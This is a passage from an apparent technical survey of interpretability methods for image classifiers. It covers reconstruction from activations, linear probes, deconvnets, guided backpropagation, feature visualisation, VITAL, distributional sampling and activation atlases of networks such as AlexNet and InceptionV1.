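| Similarity of activations (cosine), from averages | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Same top label as the original, from full maps | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Same top label as the original, from averages | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| Requested label, from the category name alone | 68% | 71% | 72% |

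Reconstructions from the full maps of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the originals, down to colours and fine details. Those from ResNet-50 had the right layout but less accurate colours and textures. The deepest maps of current classifiers can therefore retain much of the image, even though these classifiers are not trained to reproduce images.

For the last row of the table, the diffusion model made pictures from a written category name, without any activations. The classifiers recognised these pictures about as often as the reconstructions, and ResNet-50 recognised them more often. A generator can therefore match the label from the category name alone, so a matching label is weak evidence that a reconstruction reflects the activations. Layout and colour are better evidence, since the category name doesn't determine them.

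The results for averaged maps show the opposite problem, that a reconstruction can be poor even when the layer has kept the information. A classifier computes its logits directly from these averages, so they fully determine the top label, yet only about a fifth of the reconstructions kept it. The generator evidently failed to use information that was there. Similarly, in the experiments of Teterwak and colleagues, only about half of the reconstructions of correctly classified pictures received the original's label, although the label can be read directly from the logits.

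Pictures made from averaged maps still looked fairly natural, but only when the diffusion model also relied heavily on its text prompt, which asked for a high-quality, detailed and professional image. Reconstructions of paintings from ConvNeXt's full maps kept the subject but departed further from the original style than reconstructions of photographs did. In both cases, some of what the viewer sees probably comes from the diffusion model's training.

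Much like Mahendran and Vedaldi, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, searched for matching images without a pretrained generator, but they first added noise to the target activations. In the lower and middle layers of a VGG19, noisy activations that correlated with the true ones at only 0.3 could still yield an image whose pixels correlated with the original's at 0.9 or more. These layers store the image very redundantly, and recovering it required no learned knowledge of photographs. The deeper layers tolerated less noise.

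Researchers can also measure the loss one layer at a time, without reconstructing a whole picture. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear formula to predict, from a convolutional layer's output at one position, the small patch of input that the layer reads there. In AlexNet and six other networks, the share of the patch's variance they could recover fell from almost all of it in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. It stayed higher in two compact networks, at 66% in MobileNetV2 and 79% in EfficientNet-B0.

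These shares are lower limits, because larger decoders recovered more. A decoder for the whole image can also combine overlapping patches, which may be why photographs reconstructed from AlexNet's conv5 are still recognisable.

The training objective matters in newer networks too. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct pictures from the activations of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP with the same design. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four image sizes tested. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, both networks output a grid of 14 × 14 × 768 activations, which is 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the picture contains, so the size of the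 layer doesn't force it to discard anything.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one chosen property instead of reconstructing the whole image. Researchers collect the activation vectors *h* of many pictures for which they know the property *y*, such as an object's horizontal position. Keeping the network fixed, they fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*w* · *h* + *b*

comes as close as possible to *y*. They then test the formula on new pictures. For a property with categories instead of numbers, they fit one such sum per category and choose the largest. The classifiers that Donahue and colleagues trained on AlexNet's layers were linear probes for object category.

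*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, and 10,000 pictures from each of two collections, with half for fitting and half for testing. Linear formulas predicted 12 position variables from the class token's 768 activations. The average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.94, and the formulas accounted for 88% of the variation.

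The same design with random weights did worse on every variable, and its correlation for the positions of animals was below 0.4. The untrained network is a baseline here, as it is with maps, so training made the positions easier to read.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property. A low score is harder to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found such a case in two systems that combine a vision transformer with a language model. Objects and their typical colours were hard to read from the vision part with probes but became readable again in later layers, so the vision part had probably kept the information in a less accessible form.

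A more complex probe might find such information, but it could also do much of the computation itself. As Spiridonov and colleagues describe, some researchers therefore want probes to be as simple as possible, so that a good score can be attributed to the layer. Others want them to be as powerful as possible, to avoid missing information. The better choice depends on the purpose. A linear probe better indicates what a classifier's last layer can use, because that layer also computes weighted sums.

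### Information that the classifier does not use

Inversion and probes show what researchers can recover from a layer, but the classifier may never use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

AlexNet's fc7 can hold a lot of information about the image that the classifier doesn't use, because most of fc7's directions have no effect on the output of fc8. If background colour varied only along those directions, a probe could predict it perfectly and a decoder could reproduce it correctly, but it would not change any class score.

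Information can reach the logits without affecting the label. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered image details from the low-ranking scores, but the predicted category depends only on which score is highest. The same kind of information may determine the label in other pictures, and they concluded from the apple that colour can matter a great deal for classification.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested whether vision transformers that count objects use the information a probe can read from them. It compared how well a linear probe could read the count from a patch vector with how much replacing that vector changed the network's answer. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from patches containing objects, but replacing those vectors had almost no effect. By then, the class token, from which the network computes its answer, seemed to have stopped taking in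 information from the patches.

In the middle layers, the pattern was reversed. Probes could barely read the count from the object patches, but replacing those patches' vectors changed the answer. Each patch probably contributed evidence about its own object, which the network had not yet added up. Someone who chose the layer where the count was easiest to read would have studied patch vectors that the network no longer used and missed the ones its answer depended on.

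## How are single convolutional units visualised?

Inversion starts from a whole activation vector, but researchers can also pick one unit and work out which patterns activate it. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel with its whole feature map, such as channel 151 of AlexNet's conv5. The methods range from displaying the channel's activations for one image to generating a new image that activates it strongly.

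### Displaying the feature map

The simplest way to visualise a convolutional unit is to show its feature map as a greyscale image, brighter where the activation is higher. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that does this for every layer of a near-copy of AlexNet as it processes live video from the user's webcam. The program shows the 256 feature maps of conv5 as small squares, and the user can enlarge one and watch it change.

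Channel 151 responded wherever a face appeared, whether it belonged to a person, a cat or a lion, and kept responding when the face's size, pose or lighting changed. ImageNet has no "face" category, although many of its pictures contain faces. Fleuret points out in *Looking at activations* that the training labels included neither the concept of a face nor the location of any face. The network developed the detector from labels for whole pictures, presumably because faces help to identify many categories. Yosinski and colleagues found channels in conv4 and conv5 that responded in the same way to text, flowers and fruit.

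With a live camera, users can immediately test a guess about what a channel detects by covering the face or holding up something else. But a feature map shows only where a channel responds. The receptive field of a conv5 position is 163 pixels wide, so a bright cell over a face could be a response to the eyes, the hairline or the whole head.

Most channels are also harder to read than channel 151. Fleuret shows maps from AlexNet and a 152-layer ResNet, and finds that they become harder to understand with depth. The ResNet's maps contain blobs that might mark parts of objects, but a single channel usually has no clear meaning because the network spreads its information over many channels.

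### Collecting the patches that activate a unit most

To see what a channel responds to, researchers can run a large set of images through the network, record the channel's highest activation in each image, and rank the images by it. They then crop each top-ranked image to the receptive field of the position where the activation peaked. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows the top nine patches from the ImageNet validation set for each of a random selection of channels.

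These patches are real photographs, so they are easy to recognise, but they show only the extreme end of the channel's range. A conv5 channel outputs about 8.45 million activations across 50,000 validation pictures, and the top nine are roughly one in a million of these. The top nine patches for channel 151 were all human faces, with no cats or lions. For channel 2 of the same layer, they were dog faces, but the webcam program showed that the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket.

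The patches also depend on the dataset, so if a channel responds to something that the pictures don't contain, no ranking will reveal it. The extreme-range problem is easier to fix, because researchers can look beyond the top nine patches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, recommend looking at examples from the whole range of activations, which shows what activates a unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly.

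An image patch that strongly activates a unit doesn't show which of its contents the unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus found that the patches that most strongly activated one layer-5 channel in their network had little in common, and they needed another method to find out why the channel responded to those patches.

### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Their method, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, runs a trained network's operations in reverse. It involves no further training.

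1. Run a picture through the network. At each pooling step, record which position in every window held the largest activation. These records are called switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position that its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere in the window.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero, because the feature maps of the original network are never negative after the ReLU.
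5. Filter: spread each value back over the positions that the filter had read, in proportion to the filter's weights. This amounts to a convolution with the transposed filters, which are the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out the unpooling where there is no pooling, until the result is a grid of pixels.

Pooling discards the position of the largest activation in each window, so the deconvnet uses switches that record it. Suppose a window contains the activations 1, 5, 2 and 0. Pooling keeps the 5, and the switch records the second position. If the deconvnet later passes a value of 3 back to this window, it puts the 3 in the second position and zeros in the other three. The finished reconstruction resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

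The projections for the puzzling layer-5 channel showed grass. The nine photographs had different subjects but similar backgrounds, and the channel had responded to the backgrounds. The table lists what Zeiler and Fergus saw at successive layers.

| Layer | Patterns in the projections |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and edges combined with colours |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, and text |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs |
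| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

They also tracked the projections during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

The descriptions in the table are judgements by eye, but Zeiler and Fergus did check the projections' locations. They slid a grey square over three photographs and recorded the total activation of the strongest layer-5 channel. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the area that the projection had highlighted. This confirms where the channel was responding, but a drop over a dog's face doesn't show whether the channel responds to dogs, faces or dark noses.

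The projections also led them to change AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between. The second layer showed aliasing, which is false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. They attributed this to the first layer's four-pixel step. They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two, which enlarged the layer's maps after pooling from 27 × 27 to 55 × 55.

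The new second-layer projections were free of the false patterns. Top-five error on the validation images fell from 18.1% in a reproduction of AlexNet to 16.5% in the new network. The smaller filters and steps may not explain all of this improvement, because the new network also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, whereas AlexNet lacked some of these because it was split across two graphics cards.

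### Guided backpropagation

The deconvnet is similar to backpropagation, which computes the gradient, or how much an activation changes for a small change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the two methods treat convolution and pooling identically and differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation sets the returning signal to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative during the forward pass, while the deconvnet ignores that input and sets the signal to zero wherever the signal itself is negative.

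In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal if either number is negative. The table applies the three rules to four example values.

| Input to the ReLU on the way up | Signal coming back | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
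| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row explains much of the difference in appearance. Negative signals mark whatever lowers the chosen activation. Backpropagation mixes them with the positive signals, whereas guided backpropagation removes them at every layer, which leaves a cleaner picture of what raised the activation.

Springenberg and colleagues needed guided backpropagation because their ImageNet network had no pooling layers, and so no switches for the deconvnet to use. Without switches, the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable structure from the higher layers, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures. They then added pooling to the trained network to provide switches, and tried both methods on a copy of AlexNet that had used pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures.

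Guided backpropagation produces clean pictures, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The method doesn't compute a true gradient, so its values no longer measure the effect of changing a pixel. The photograph also affects the result through the pattern of active ReLUs, and may account for some of the sharp outlines. An untrained network would again provide a baseline.

Both methods are also biased by the photographs they start from. If the nine top patches contain no flowers, tracing them back to pixels will not show any flowers.

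### Feature visualisation by gradient ascent

Feature visualisation needs no photograph. A program searches for an image *x*, much as in inversion, but now it maximises

*a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the chosen activation and *R*(*x*) a penalty for unnatural images. It starts from noise or a plain image and repeats the update

*x* ← *r*(*x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*).

Here ∂*a*/∂*x* is the gradient and η is the step size. The function *r*, which can replace the penalty, makes the image slightly more natural after each step, for example by blurring it.

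For a convolutional channel, *a* can be the activation at one position, so only the pixels in that position's receptive field change. It can also combine the activations of the whole feature map, which tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern. Olah and colleagues used the whole channel for most of their images.

#### Why the unconstrained result looks like noise

Without a penalty or another constraint, the search produces speckle that activates the unit very strongly. One reason is that, with so many pixels, faint speckle can affect the activation much more than a smooth change of the same strength. For example, the receptive field of a conv5 position contains 163 × 163 × 3 = 79,707 numbers. Suppose the gradient for each is 0.001 in size, with a random sign, and the activation changes in proportion. Changing every number by one brightness level, in whichever direction increases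 the activation, adds almost 80 to it. Raising every number by one level changes the activation by only about 0.3, because the positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

The gradient also seems to favour fine detail. Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to pooling and to convolutions that move several pixels at a time, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they don't fully understand these patterns. Yosinski and colleagues report that in conv1, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges only 5.4. They hypothesise that later layers compensate by giving the fine filters larger weights, which would also amplify fine detail in the gradient as it passes back through them.

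#### Penalties and random shifts

Simonyan and colleagues used the simplest penalty, λ|*x*|², which discourages extreme pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues combined four operations: shrinking all pixel values slightly, blurring, zeroing the faintest pixels, and zeroing the pixels that contribute least to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another. One of these showed coarse shapes, and another showed a few important regions on an empty background. The same unit can therefore look different under different penalties, and blurring removes real edges along with the speckle.

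Randomly moving, rotating or rescaling the image a little before each step also reduces the speckle, because the image then has to activate the unit in many slightly different positions. Speckle that depends on exact alignment with the pooling windows stops activating the unit when it moves by a pixel, whereas an eye or a wheel still activates it. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then moved it again by up to 8 pixels.

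#### Frequency-based image parameters

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of brightness to fine ripples. The program can adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, then compute the image with an inverse Fourier transform. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that the same adjustment changes a broad wave more than a fine one, because broad waves are stronger in natural images. They also separated the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

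The scaling is needed because plain gradient steps on unscaled waves would follow the same path as steps on pixels. It affects which images the search is likely to reach, but not which images activate the unit most. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently points towards it, so real edges survive better than they do under blurring.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied frequency-based search with random shifts to more recent networks. In MobileNet, a compact convolutional classifier, the images for channels in early layers showed edges and stripes, those for middle layers showed honeycombs and spirals, and those for late layers showed fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Zeiler and Fergus saw a similar progression in 2013.

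A vision transformer has no convolutional channels after its first step, so Zhu and Cangelosi chose one entry of the patch vectors and combined its values over all patches. In ViT-B/16, the images for layers 1 and 2 showed dots and stripes, and the images were markedly more complex by layer 5. The class images were more diffuse than those from the convolutional networks. These comparisons were also made by eye, and the method used to search for images may suit some architectures better than others.

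#### Learned generators

The strongest constraint is a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The program adjusts the generator's input until the resulting image activates the unit, so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph. Olah and colleagues consider these visualisations the most photorealistic, but warn that, as in inversion, some of what the viewer sees may come from the generator.

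The choice is therefore how strongly to constrain the generated images. Unconstrained images avoid the coincidences in a dataset, such as grass behind every dog, but are unlike anything the network normally receives. A strong constraint makes the images look natural but brings the coincidences back. A generated image that people can't recognise is weak evidence about how the unit behaves on photographs, even if it activates the unit very strongly.

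### Matching real activations: VITAL

On large recent networks, feature visualisation still tends to produce repeated fragments, odd colours and irrelevant background. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) attribute this to maximising a single activation. They instead search for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real pictures.

For a unit inside the network, VITAL first collects the image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. It runs these reference patches through the network and, for every channel in a few earlier layers, sorts the activations from all positions by size. It then adjusts a generated image until its sorted activations match the average of the sorted reference lists. Sorting discards position, so the image need not copy the layout of any patch.

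Suppose a channel has four positions and its sorted reference activations average 6, 1, 0 and 0, meaning a strong response at only one position. An image full of repeated fragments might give 7, 6, 5 and 4. The mean squared difference is (1 + 25 + 25 + 16) / 4 = 16.75. To reduce this, the program removes most of the repeats, which ordinary gradient ascent might well have rewarded.

VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching, to remove irrelevant background. For example, birds often stand on grass, so the reference patches for a beak detector may activate grass channels too. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the earlier activations according to their contributions. If grass contributes nothing to the beak detector, its activations are multiplied by zero.

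Görgün and colleagues tested the method on class units by checking whether CLIP, which was not used to make the images, could identify the intended category. MACO, a frequency-based method from 2023, fixes the strengths of the waves that make up an image at values typical of photographs and searches only for their positions.

| Images | CLIP's accuracy, images from ResNet-50 | CLIP's accuracy, images from ViT-L/16 |
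|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based search | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Photographs that the network classified correctly | 69.1% | 64.8% |

The gap is very large, and people also rated VITAL's images as clearer. But VITAL uses photographs of the category as references and the other two methods in the table don't, which may explain part of its advantage. For units inside the network, its images also reflect any bias in the top patches. If a channel's references are all dog faces, VITAL will probably produce a dog face, even if the channel also responds to flowers. Complex spatial arrangements remain difficult for all the methods, and VITAL takes two to three minutes to visualise an inner unit.

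### Sampling from a distribution: the method of May 2026

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that no single image can explain a feature. They ask how the population of natural images would change if it had to activate the feature more strongly on average. Among all populations with a given average activation, they choose the one closest to natural images, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that t-SNE uses. The solution is

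*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an image in nature, *s*(*x*) its activation, and β a number that sets how strongly to favour high activations.

The table compares this soft weighting with the usual practice of keeping every picture above a cut-off, for an imaginary feature that takes only three values.

| Activation | Share of natural images | Cut-off at 4 | Cut-off at 6 | Soft weighting, β = 0.5 |
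|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 9% | 90% | 0% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 42.6% |

With the cut-off at 4, nine in ten of the selected pictures only just pass. Raising the cut-off to 6 replaces all of those pictures, and the feature may then seem to mean something else. Soft weighting changes gradually with β and keeps some examples from every level.

For the same reason, gradient ascent can produce an untypical image even with a good penalty. It searches for the single most probable image, which may look unlike almost all the images that are typical under the same formula. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads.

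Zhou and colleagues draw samples using a diffusion model that already produces natural images. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, measures the feature's activation on it, and nudges the process towards higher activation. The method uses no text prompt because many visual features are hard to put into words.

They tested the method on a convolutional version of DINOv3. They targeted features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activation vectors as combinations of a few learned features, rather than single channels, but the formula works for any activation, including a channel's. For 100 random features at similar activations, their samples scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text.

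Image quality is a limited test, since a diffusion model makes good-looking images whatever the target. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to. Their method is also slower than gradient ascent and needs more memory, and they did not compare its images with VITAL's.

### The same steps on a fully connected unit

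Every one of these steps changes when the target is a unit in fc6 or fc7.

| Step | A channel in conv5 | A unit in fc7 |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the response | A 13 × 13 map | A single number |
| Collecting top examples | Patches up to 163 pixels wide | Whole pictures |
| Tracing back to pixels | From one chosen position | From the unit's only activation |
| Gradient ascent | Can target one position or the whole map | Always involves the whole image |

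A fully connected unit has no feature map, so its output doesn't show where in the image it responded. If an fc7 unit is highly active for a leopard in a tree, the cause could be the spots, the branches or both. Tracing the activation back to pixels is therefore more useful for these units than for those in conv5. Simonyan and colleagues extended gradient pictures to fully connected units, and Springenberg and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to fc8.

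In the webcam program, the responses of fc6 and fc7 changed noticeably with tiny changes in the input, sometimes from camera noise alone, while many conv5 detectors remained stable. Most of the scenes contained none of ImageNet's categories, so the later layers may be more stable on the kinds of images they were trained on.

Gradient ascent can increase a fully connected unit's activation by changing any part of the image, so it often draws repeated parts, such as several ostrich heads instead of one ostrich. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) reduced this repetition by starting with heavy smoothing, which gives one blurred object in the middle, and then refining the centre more than the edges. For class units in fc8, both they and Simonyan et al. maximised the logit. A search that maximises the probability instead can raise it by lowering the other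 classes' scores, without drawing the intended object.

Fully connected units can also respond to very different pictures. The image generated for one fc6 unit looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 pictures that activated it most included both, as well as whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested "something underwater" as its best description. Even after tracing the activations back to pixels, they could not tell whether the unit represents this broad idea or whether their method had merged several patterns.

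### Several images from different starting points

A single generated image shows either one of the things a unit responds to or a mixture of several. An easy remedy is to generate several images, starting each search from different random noise. Yosinski and colleagues published nine images per unit. The variety between runs rose sharply from conv5 to fc6. But random starts can all lead to the same image, so Nguyen and colleagues chose the starting points deliberately.

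1. Compute the fc7 activations of the roughly 1,300 training pictures in the class.
2. Reduce them to 50 dimensions with PCA and then to two with t-SNE.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Run gradient ascent from each of the ten blurred averages.

One method for visualising hidden units takes the 1,000 validation pictures or patches that activate a unit most and clusters the activations they produce in that unit's layer.

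Visualisations of the "bell pepper" unit showed a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those of the "grocery store" unit showed rows of fruit, a cashier and a shopfront. Units in conv1 and conv2 showed no distinct variants. From conv3 upwards, the variants differed more and more, first in angle and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object.

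The clusters come from a t-SNE map, which can exaggerate divisions or create false ones. This does limited harm because the clusters only supply starting points, and each finished image still has to activate the unit. The greater risk is that an image keeps the colours and layout of its starting point even though the unit would activate without them. Comparing the activation before and after the search shows how much the search increased it, and changing the background would test whether the background affects it.

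The search sometimes moves away from the subject of its starting image. Two unrelated average images, one of a white photocopier and one of a truck, turned into a yellow dog, which suggests that the unit responds much more strongly to the dog. Stuffed peppers turned into whole peppers. When Nguyen and colleagues started the search for the "fishing reel" unit from a picture of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of a reel, so fish evidently raise the score for reels. Ten starting points can still miss a variant, because the user chooses the number of clusters.

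Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they multiplied the feature maps of every pair of channels in the layer, position by position, and summed the products. The sums form a table of which channels are active together. The term lowers the score when the cosine similarity between two images' tables is high.

In GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier from 2014, generating several images for each unit and rewarding differences between them revealed one unit that responded to several kinds of ball and another that responded to cats, foxes and cars. The second unit's mixture casts doubt on whether single units are the right thing to visualise. The reward can also produce unnatural variations, or add eyes where they don't belong, so the images need checking against real pictures. For one unit, the ordinary search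 without this reward produced the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that fur was the common element. The real pictures that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

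## Can a map show features instead of photographs?

Karpathy's map of fc7 shows which photographs have similar activations, but viewers have to guess what those photographs have in common. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the photographs with generated images. Each image on their map, called an activation atlas, shows the pattern that best fits the average of many similar activation vectors. They built atlases for InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

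### Building an atlas

1. Run one million random ImageNet training pictures through the network. From each picture, keep the activation vector at one random position in the chosen layer, avoiding the edges.
2. Place the vectors on a plane with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the plane, and average the full activation vectors of all the points in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average by feature visualisation.
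5. Put each image in its cell, scaled if desired by the number of vectors it represents.

The whole process takes several minutes to several hours. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often sufficient. Each vector comes from a single position, so an atlas of a convolutional layer maps image patches rather than whole pictures.

The usual way to visualise a direction *v* is to search for an image whose activation vector *h* has the largest dot product with *v*. But a dot product can be large simply because *h* is long, even if its activations are in the wrong proportions. The atlas therefore multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity:

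(*h* · *v*) × cos(*h*, *v*)^*n* = (*h* · *v*)^(*n*+1) / (|*h*| |*v*|)^*n*.

Suppose that a layer has two units and the average vector in a cell is (3, 4). The table compares two candidate images.

| Candidate's activations | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Score with *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| (20, 0) | 60 | 0.6 | 7.8 |

The dot product alone is higher for the second candidate, which doesn't activate the second unit at all. The combined score is higher for the first, which has the right proportions. The combined score still increases with activation strength, so the finished image shows what kind of pattern the average represents but not how strongly the pattern was present in the photographs.

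In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) reused the method with a power of 4 and kept the cosine factor from falling below 0.1. This floor probably helps at the start of the search, when the activations of a noise image may be almost at right angles to the target and the score would otherwise hardly change from one step to the next. Both groups also whitened the activations, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. Carter and colleagues found that whitening could improve the images but did not fully understand why.

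Each cell also has a label, the class its vectors support most. To find it, the program estimates how much each vector contributes to each logit by multiplying every activation by the logit's gradient and adding the products. If a vector has two channels, with activations of 2 and 1, and their gradients for "sandbar" are 0.5 and −0.2, its estimated contribution to that logit is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The program then averages the contributions over the cell and picks the class with the highest average.

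The logits are a linear function of the activations in mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, so this calculation is accurate there. For earlier layers, the calculation uses a linear approximation of the rest of the network, and the result depends on what else is in the picture. The contributions from early layers are also very small, so their labels are fairly arbitrary.

### The atlases of InceptionV1

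In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, one corner contains eyes, fur and noses. Below them are animals' backs, then legs standing on various surfaces, then bare ground, and finally beaches and water. Other regions contain text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by colour.

The labels show that many classes share these features. Cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus". ImageNet has very few classes for people, and the cells that show people have labels such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The people in these cells have a uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

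The atlases of other layers fit the progression that Zeiler and Fergus saw in single channels. An early layer, mixed3b, contains textures and simple patterns. The mixed4a atlas has a vague area for mammals, and by mixed4b animals and people have separated. The images in mixed5b correspond more closely to the output classes.

Some features also combine. In mixed4c, sand and water appear in different cells that both strongly support "sandbar", while in mixed5b a single cell shows them together. Similarly, the cells of mixed4d that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network needs the cranes and water to tell the two classes apart.

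Sand and water may merge partly because of patch size, as in the patch maps by Yu and colleagues, since a position in mixed5b is more likely to cover both the beach and the sea. An atlas can't show how much of the change comes from the larger patch and how much from what the network has learned to do with it.

Readers can also trace paths across an atlas, for example from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, or from one person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues point out that they drew these paths on the finished map. A path that is smooth on the plane may therefore jump about in the full activation space.

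### Testing the atlas with patches

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged activations horizontally by how much more they supported one class than the other, and used t-SNE to group similar ones vertically. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one image on the scuba diver side showed something round, shiny and metallic. That image most strongly supported "steam locomotive", so the network seemed to use the same feature for locomotives and air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", an image on the shark side looked like a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball.

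These readings led to testable predictions. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top label to "great white shark", and using a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

They then tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training pictures of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 pictures. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they could choose the best size for the patch and the best of the four corners to put it in. As a control, they pasted on patches of random noise to check that the objects did more than cover up evidence for the original class.

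The result supports the view that the atlas showed features the network uses. But noise patches can't show how much the atlas helped in choosing the objects, since other everyday objects might have worked too. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they say some comparisons yield no effective patches. Patches that a program optimises to fool the network work much more reliably.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) describes a way to search for such patches without human judgement. About a fifth of its 5,000 best natural patches changed the label as intended in at least half of the pictures. Between dissimilar classes, only 1 patch in 1,000 did so. Whales and sharks are similar classes, as are snorkels and scuba divers, so the atlas patches were tested on relatively easy cases. An atlas may be most useful for explaining why a patch works,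 since a search can find patches without one.

### Atlases of fully connected layers

A fully connected layer has only one activation vector per picture, so making its atlas doesn't require picking a random position in each picture. Gilboa and Gur-Ari made atlases of the penultimate layer in small networks, varying the number of units in that layer. On handwritten digits, networks with 20 and 2,048 units both reached 99.0% accuracy. The wider network's atlas had separate areas for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar, but the narrower network's did not.

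They found similar differences on CIFAR-10. The wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by whether they faced left or right, although the wide network was no more accurate than the narrow one.

To test this without a map, Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks on three broad categories from CIFAR-100, such as aquatic mammals. They then froze the networks and trained a new last layer to tell apart the narrower categories within each, such as otters and seals. Wider networks did better on the new task, even though width made almost no difference on the original one. The wider networks' penultimate layers had therefore kept more usable detail than the training labels required.

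### Limits of the grid and the averages

An atlas shows only the activations in its sample. Carter and colleagues used training pictures to see what the network had learned to recognise, but an atlas of the same network made from medical scans would look different. The layout depends on the UMAP settings, and the size of the grid cells matters just as the width of the bars does in a histogram. If the cells are too large, an unusual feature can disappear into an average. The interactive version partly deals with this by using smaller cells as the user zooms in.

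Similar features appear at unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, so viewers can't follow a feature from one to the next by its position. The same is true of two slightly different models, which is why Carter and colleagues considered atlases inadequate for guiding improvements to a network.

An atlas also doesn't show how features combine. A layer's units can combine in a huge number of ways, and the atlas shows the common combinations as finished images. If a cell shows a dog's head on grass, a viewer can't tell which part of the vector represents the grass, or what would happen if sand replaced it.

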